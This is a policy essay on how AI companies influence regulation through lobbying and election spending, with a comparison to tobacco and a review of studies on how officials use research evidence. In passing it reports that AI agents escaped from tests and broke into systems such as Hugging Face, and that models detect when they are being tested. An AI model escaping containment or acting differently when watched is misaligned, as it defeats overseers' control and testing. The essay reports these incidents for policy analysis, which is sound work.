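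AI companies' spending on lobbying has kept rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any big technology company. These totals come from federal disclosures and cover lobbying on all subjects, so they overstate what Meta in particular spent on AI lobbying.

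The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June, focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overlooked Anthropic's spending when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is right, though, that companies with a direct interest in the rules can afford more meetings than most researchers can.

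Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent, which subjects it lobbied on and whom it contacted, but not what its lobbyists said or which evidence they left out. Scientists can answer a misleading claim made in a public comment if they notice it, but not one made to an official in a private meeting.

The best evidence that industry pressure changed a federal measure comes from the June 2026 executive order, in which David Sacks reportedly secured a shorter testing period. Sacks was an adviser rather than a registered lobbyist for a developer, and his argument was more about competition with China than about the science. Lobbying can affect how much officials care about a finding without changing what they believe about it.

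### Election money

AI companies and their investors also funded super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million.

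The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

A legislator elsewhere might conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law will attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. That fear could stop a bill even if the evidence for it were strong, and it would not appear in any docket. But Bores also attracted millions in support, and because he lost to another advocate of AI safety, his defeat is weak evidence that voters disliked the issue.

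The general election gave legislators less reason to fear the super PACs. By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes this to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

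### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues place the AI industry's influence in a longer history. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased science to cast doubt on the risks, then argued that there was too little evidence to act. According to Casper and colleagues, this delayed regulation in each case until long after people needed it.

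To show the resemblance, they print three statements without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which industry each concerns. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer arguing against action on climate change, and the third is from the 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. All three call for more evidence before the government acts.

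Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco. He helped run the company's campaign of denial but later turned against it, writing that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The AI industry's calls for more evidence resemble the tobacco industry's, but this proves little, because people who are right to want more evidence use the same words. The calls also differ because smoking had already killed many people. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers and linked their habit to fatal disease. In 2024 nobody had yet observed the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and they may never occur.

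The comparison also fails because AI companies publish warnings about their own products. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, but Anthropic said publicly that Mythos could break into major operating systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests, and their chief executives asked the UN Security Council for shared systems for reporting incidents. Some of their employees have also issued warnings while still working in the industry, whereas Green spoke out only after he had split with his company.

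Tran and colleagues cite research on US tobacco rules which found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. In federal comments on AI, by contrast, no group differed reliably from businesses in its share of preprints. The two studies measured slightly different things, but the AI result gives no sign that companies relied on weaker science than their critics did.

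The comparison with tobacco companies fits better when applied to what AI companies withhold. A developer can publish an alarming report and still decide which figures to leave out. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins but never submitted the report on the RubyGems incident that the EU's AI Act required. Governments can learn from the tobacco case to require disclosure even from a company that seems candid, because it may stop being candid when disclosure would hurt its business.

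### Do warnings also serve the companies?

Other critics say some companies and donors exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that suit them. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see Anthropic's campaign for regulation as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

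Anthropic gave the $40 million to Public First Action in two donations. Sledge describes Public First Action as a non-profit associated with the super PAC network and reports that Anthropic barred it from using the money for elections. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. Both accounts could be true if the $3 million came from other donors, but Anthropic's gift may still have freed those donors' money for the campaign.

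Large companies can benefit from costly rules that smaller ones struggle to meet. A licence for frontier models, which Bengio has proposed, could have that effect. Export controls, one of Anthropic's main lobbying subjects, could also benefit the company if they hold back its Chinese rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to explain this way, because the law largely spares the start-ups that a dominant company might want to burden.

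Warnings can also harm the company that makes them. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the administration made the company shut off two newer models on safety grounds. Issuing warnings would have been a considerable risk for a company that only wanted to advertise its products.

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may also influence the research by paying for work on the dangers that worry them most. In the count of conference research, about 5% of the safety papers credited one such donor, Open Philanthropy. The largest topic in the count was models' internal workings rather than catastrophes. Donors may have more influence over the reports and policy advice that the count leaves out. Research they fund deserves the same scrutiny as research that companies fund, including public disclosure of the funder and the terms.

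A self-interested warning may still be true, and officials can sometimes check it without knowing the motive behind it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic's account of how much AI is speeding up its research is much harder to check, because most of the evidence that METR found informative is still confidential.

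## Do officials use research when they have it, and what stops them?

AI companies withhold some evidence from governments, but officials also leave much of the evidence they receive unused. Researchers in other fields have measured how often this happens, in one case by giving findings to a random group of mayors and later checking what they had done. Most officials in these studies were willing to learn. Whether a finding then changed a policy depended less on its strength than experts expected, and more on whether someone was already responsible for acting on it.

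### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

The clearest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied the mayors of 1,818 towns and cities who attended a convention run by an association of municipalities. Working with the association, they invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials that had measured how well such letters worked, and the mayors took home a printed summary.

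About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months after the convention, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality sent reminder letters. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, being invited would have raised it by only about four points on average.

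This was an easy case for getting officials to act on research, because the letters were cheap and simple and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Some mayors may have acted because they had just learned that such letters existed, or because the session reminded them about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

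In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then see the results of a real study if they gave up tickets in a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more tickets for large studies than for small ones, and changed their estimates more after reading the large ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

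### What US cities did with their own trials

US city governments had even better reasons to use the evidence they received, because they had helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about overdue traffic fines. City staff had helped to write the messages and had settled any legal or political objections before the trial began. Afterwards they received a short report and a presentation of the results.

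From March 2021, the researchers asked each department whether it had gone on to use any of the messages it tested. Departments had done so after 27% of the trials. A policy brief on the study (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners.

| Type of trial | Adoption that experts predicted | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Message had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% |
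| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% |
| City already sent a similar message | 41% | 67% |

Cities were barely more likely to adopt a message that had clearly worked than one that had not. Adoption was 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% for the third with the largest, but this difference could be due to chance. With only 73 trials, the researchers could have missed a moderate influence of the evidence on cities' decisions.

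The difference between new and existing messages is much too large to explain that way. Staff only had to change the wording of a letter the city already sent, but nobody had the job of sending a letter again if the trial had introduced it. Ignorance of the results is an unlikely explanation, because staff who said they remembered the results were correct in 14 of 15 cases. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

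### How officials revise their beliefs

Officials may also misread the evidence they take seriously. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them hypothetical results better or worse than they had expected, and asked again.

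Statisticians have a standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4. If the two are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate is 3. If the study's variance is three times as large, k is one quarter and the new estimate is 2.5.

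The participants gave imprecise results too much weight compared with precise ones. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. These biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, and to be too confident about it. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the researchers' biases were not measurably different from the policymakers', so technical training may not remove such biases.

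Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials did not respond more strongly to good news, so that bias is less well established. The two studies agree more closely on how people handle uncertainty. The Brazilian officials responded to sample size, though probably less than they should have. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better from sample sizes than from the equivalent confidence intervals.

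AI evaluators could easily apply this. When the British and American testing institutes reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, they gave readers the sample size. An official who read only "10%" might not realise how uncertain that figure is. By a standard calculation, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 44%.

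### Regulators and outside evidence

In a survey by Topazian and colleagues (cited by Tran and colleagues), 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Love's study of federal rules is less encouraging. Most citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a regulator can learn from a comment and still have good reasons to reject the proposed change. Former officials may also remember themselves as more open to evidence than they were.

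### Two parties, two sets of studies

American politicians of different parties mostly cite different research. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both sides. If party had not affected the choice of papers, the figure would have been 12% to 13%.

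Part of the gap arises because the parties work on different subjects, but it remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. The left-leaning group cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the right-leaning group cited work on lost jobs. Similarly, one think tank writing about AI and employment could cite the American figures while another cites the conflicting Danish ones.

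Documents from committees under Democratic control were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Republicans' lower trust in scientists may be one reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, and found that 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Political professionals in both parties trusted scientists more than their party's voters did.

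A later paper suggests that AI research will have difficulty gaining acceptance across party lines. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that computer science papers were cited by both sides at only 20% to 25% of the rate expected by chance. For economics papers, it was about half the expected rate. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older, and fewer of them were preprints, whereas AI safety research is mostly recent and much of it appears in preprints.

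These data on Congress and think tanks end around 2021, before most lawmakers had thought much about frontier models. Some AI findings have since won support in both parties. The Democrat Ro Khanna and the Republican Ted Budd, for example, both pressed the administration over the American testing centre's findings. Both wrote about matters that affect national security and competition with China, on which the parties often agree.

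### What carries over to AI

Existing routines probably matter for AI policy too. California's expert report influenced SB 53 within three weeks, at a time when Senator Wiener already had the bill before the legislature and only needed to amend it. The EU's scientific panel got its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office was already sending requests for information. By contrast, no procedure required governments to respond to the second *International AI Safety Report* when it appeared before the New Delhi summit. These cases fit the pattern in the US cities, though other differences between the cases could also explain the outcomes.

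The encouraging result from Brazil is harder to apply to AI safety. The mayors learned that a particular measure worked, whereas most AI safety research describes dangers. An official who accepts that AI agents can escape from test environments still does not know whether licensing, audits or incident reports would prevent the most harm. Few places have had such rules long enough for anyone to measure their effects. AI rules also cost more than sending letters, and powerful companies oppose some of them.

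Officials may also have different dangers in mind from the researchers who advise them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that almost every policymaker she meets is "very, very upset" about harmful AI-generated images (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). She said officials also care about cybersecurity but may lose interest if the discussion becomes too theoretical. This is one minister's impression, drawn largely from her counterparts in Southeast Asia, and a survey might give a different picture. But it suggests why a report on loss of control could fail to interest officials who already consider AI a serious problem.

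### Research, law and technology move at different speeds

The papers that congressional committees cited were about eight years old on average. A committee citing papers of that age in 2026 would be using AI research from 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. Papers can stay useful that long in a field such as tax policy, but measurements of what AI can do are only of historical interest after eight years.

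One remedy is to produce evidence faster. Both international assessments now do this by publishing short updates between their main reports. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out before Moonshot AI published the model's weights, but neither institute had the power to stop the company. Faster research helps most when an official has the power to use it and a procedure for doing so, such as a rule agreed in advance.

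Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed starting the research earlier. She told the New Delhi panel that the Human Genome Project had set aside 3% of its research budget around 1990 to study the possible harms of human genetics. When someone later edited human genes illegally, scientists around the world had already discussed why this was wrong. Nelson acknowledged that such research can't prevent every abuse. Her example shows that early research can prepare scientists, but nobody can say how the world would have reacted without it.

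For AI, governments would have to provide this kind of public funding without controlling the leading projects. The Human Genome Project was largely a public programme, so its funders could decide how to divide the money. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government would have to tax them, persuade them to fund the research, or pay for it itself.

### Few officials have technical training

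The US Congress had its own advisers on new technology, in the Office of Technology Assessment, until it defunded the office in 1995. Furnas and colleagues observe that committees now deal with more issues, in less time and with less expertise of their own. This may be one reason they cite more outside research than they used to.

California's incident-reporting law shows how technical the details can be. It did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, partly because the break-in happened during a test. An adviser who had run such tests might have noticed that an agent can do real damage during one. But the state's own experts had recommended a narrow list of incidents, so technical knowledge would not necessarily have prevented the omission.

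Congress could revive its technology office, and governments can hire researchers themselves. The UK has gone furthest, with a large testing institute whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, told the New Delhi panel that he also favours funding programmes in which researchers and policymakers work on policy options together, and small trials of new policies.

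The evidence that these arrangements lead to better decisions is only modest. In the US trials, cities that still employed the person who had worked on the trial adopted the message 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dutch health officials also used research more when they had taken part in it, though partly to justify decisions they had already made.

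Some evidence also supports training. Vivalt and Coville cite experiments in which officials interpreted evidence better after learning statistics, using decision aids or discussing it with others. But even a well-informed government can ignore its own specialists. According to reports, the White House largely ignored its specialists when it made Anthropic shut off two models in June 2026.

### Experts disagree in public

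Legislators who seek expert advice on AI can usually find an expert who agrees with them. Turing Award winners were on both sides of the debate over SB 1047. Someone with no technical training could not easily tell whether they disagreed about the facts, about how well the bill would work, or about how much risk is acceptable.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the field's leading conference try to settle some of these disputes. Thousands of papers produce evidence and the *International AI Safety Report* gathers it, but when Bommasani wrote the proposal, there was no established process for working out what experts agree on. The report's team already had a heavy workload, and the summits were too political for this task.

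More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so the conference could draw on far more scientists than any committee. Bommasani wants it to start with pilot projects based on the methods of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. The IPCC's authors meet repeatedly and work towards agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the alternatives and use standard terms for how likely each claim is. Bommasani does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything, and wants the process to record their doubts along with what they agree on.

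This would help officials separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Scientists could probably agree, for example, on how often models detect that they are being tested, even if they disagree about whether governments should license developers. NeurIPS is a more questionable choice. Its members know how to build AI, but judging a licensing system also takes lawyers, economists and people who have worked in regulation.

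NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this the way it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside and let someone else read the paper. If everyone with a financial interest in AI regulation stepped aside, NeurIPS would lose many of the people whose agreement was meant to influence policymakers.

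The United Nations has since created its scientific panel on AI, which works by broad consensus and does not help run an industry conference. The panel has forty members, far fewer than the NeurIPS community, but governments know who they are. If NeurIPS set up a rival process that reached different conclusions, officials could again choose the experts they preferred. Bommasani acknowledges that parallel efforts can make consensus harder to reach.

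Agreement among scientists can support a treaty between willing governments, but it has not given rival politicians a shared body of evidence. The IPCC's reports have informed major climate agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Yet after three decades of IPCC assessments, climate was one of the areas in which Furnas and Wang found little research that both American parties cited.

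### Reports describe risks without giving options

The main international assessments leave policy recommendations to governments. In New Delhi, Bengio suggested adding a step in which scientists, economists and other researchers set out several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and explain the likely consequences of each without choosing between them. He thought this would help because policymakers have to balance values and interests, and scientists should not do that for them.

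For example, such a paper on incident reporting could compare a rule that covers only deaths and serious damage with one that also covers near misses. It could estimate how many reports each rule would produce and how many staff a regulator would need, and check whether each rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators would still decide how much burden to put on developers.

Some evidence supports Bengio's idea. The Brazilian mayors heard about a specific policy, and the former environmental regulators valued technical recommendations. In the experiment on early childhood, officials whose opinion of the programme improved were willing to pay more for practical advice on running it. But a ready-made option is not enough by itself. The US cities had finished letters, with results from their own residents, and still used them only about a quarter of the time.

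Nelson, by contrast, thought the *International AI Safety Report* was right not to direct policy, and pointed out that its chapters already discuss what their findings imply for policymakers. "I think we all know what needs to be done," she said. She hoped the report would support politicians who had to make hard decisions.

Her point applies well to incident reporting, which scientists, company leaders and several governments already support. More analysis might improve the details of a reporting rule, but its supporters probably need other things more. Bengio's proposal would be more useful on questions where people who agree on the facts still don't know what would work, such as how to limit the misuse of open-weight models.

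Even a neutral list of options requires judgement about what to leave out. Some researchers would call a list on frontier AI timid if it omitted a pause in development, and some governments would call it political if it included one. The writers could reduce this problem by letting governments and critics propose options, while keeping control over the analysis of each.

### Officials fear losing ground to rivals

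A government can believe a warning and still refuse to act because it thinks a competitor won't act either. President Trump gave competition with China as his reason for calling off the AI order in May 2026, but he later signed a milder version. Rivalry therefore seems to have weakened the measure without preventing it.

Teo argued in New Delhi that safety can help a country compete. Singapore does not make aircraft, she said, but it could not have a thriving airport without caring about how others build and maintain planes. Likewise, people will adopt AI widely only if they can trust it. This argument suits a small country that buys its technology from abroad. It is less likely to persuade the United States or China, whose leaders may believe they would gain more from developing advanced AI first than from making it safe.

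The usual proposal for those two countries is an agreement that binds both. Bengio told the panel that such agreements would eventually need technology to verify compliance, and that the world was "far from that". Without it, each side could reasonably suspect the other of cheating. Scientists can therefore reduce this obstacle through technical work as well as warnings, for example by developing ways to check how much computing power a country uses for training.

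Governments can start with measures that would do them little harm if the other side cheated. The narrow US–China deal on AI incidents is one example. A country that reports an accident gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to slow its research.

### Voters' concern may not decide elections

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, even if that slows innovation somewhat. But these polls don't show whether people would change their vote over it. A politician who expects people to vote on prices or health care can ignore their views on AI with little electoral risk, and has more reason to do so if AI companies will spend heavily against supporters of regulation.

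It is also hard to tell from election results what voters think about AI. For example, Alex Bores lost his New York race to another advocate of AI safety, so neither party could learn from the result how many votes the issue was worth.

Politicians sometimes act without an electoral reward. In Brazil, mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to attend the session and adopt the reminder letters as those who could. But few people oppose reminder letters. When a policy has organised opponents, as many AI rules do, politicians have a greater need for voters who will defend them.

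Teo would begin with the harms that voters already complain about. In 2025 Singapore passed a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone reports them. The law shows that a government can move quickly when the harm is familiar and the remedy clear. Teo also believes that practical work of this kind keeps policymakers interested and builds a basis for wider cooperation, but the law is weaker evidence for that. Officials who have dealt with harmful images may go on to deal with less visible dangers, but they may also find that voters are satisfied and no longer press them to do more.
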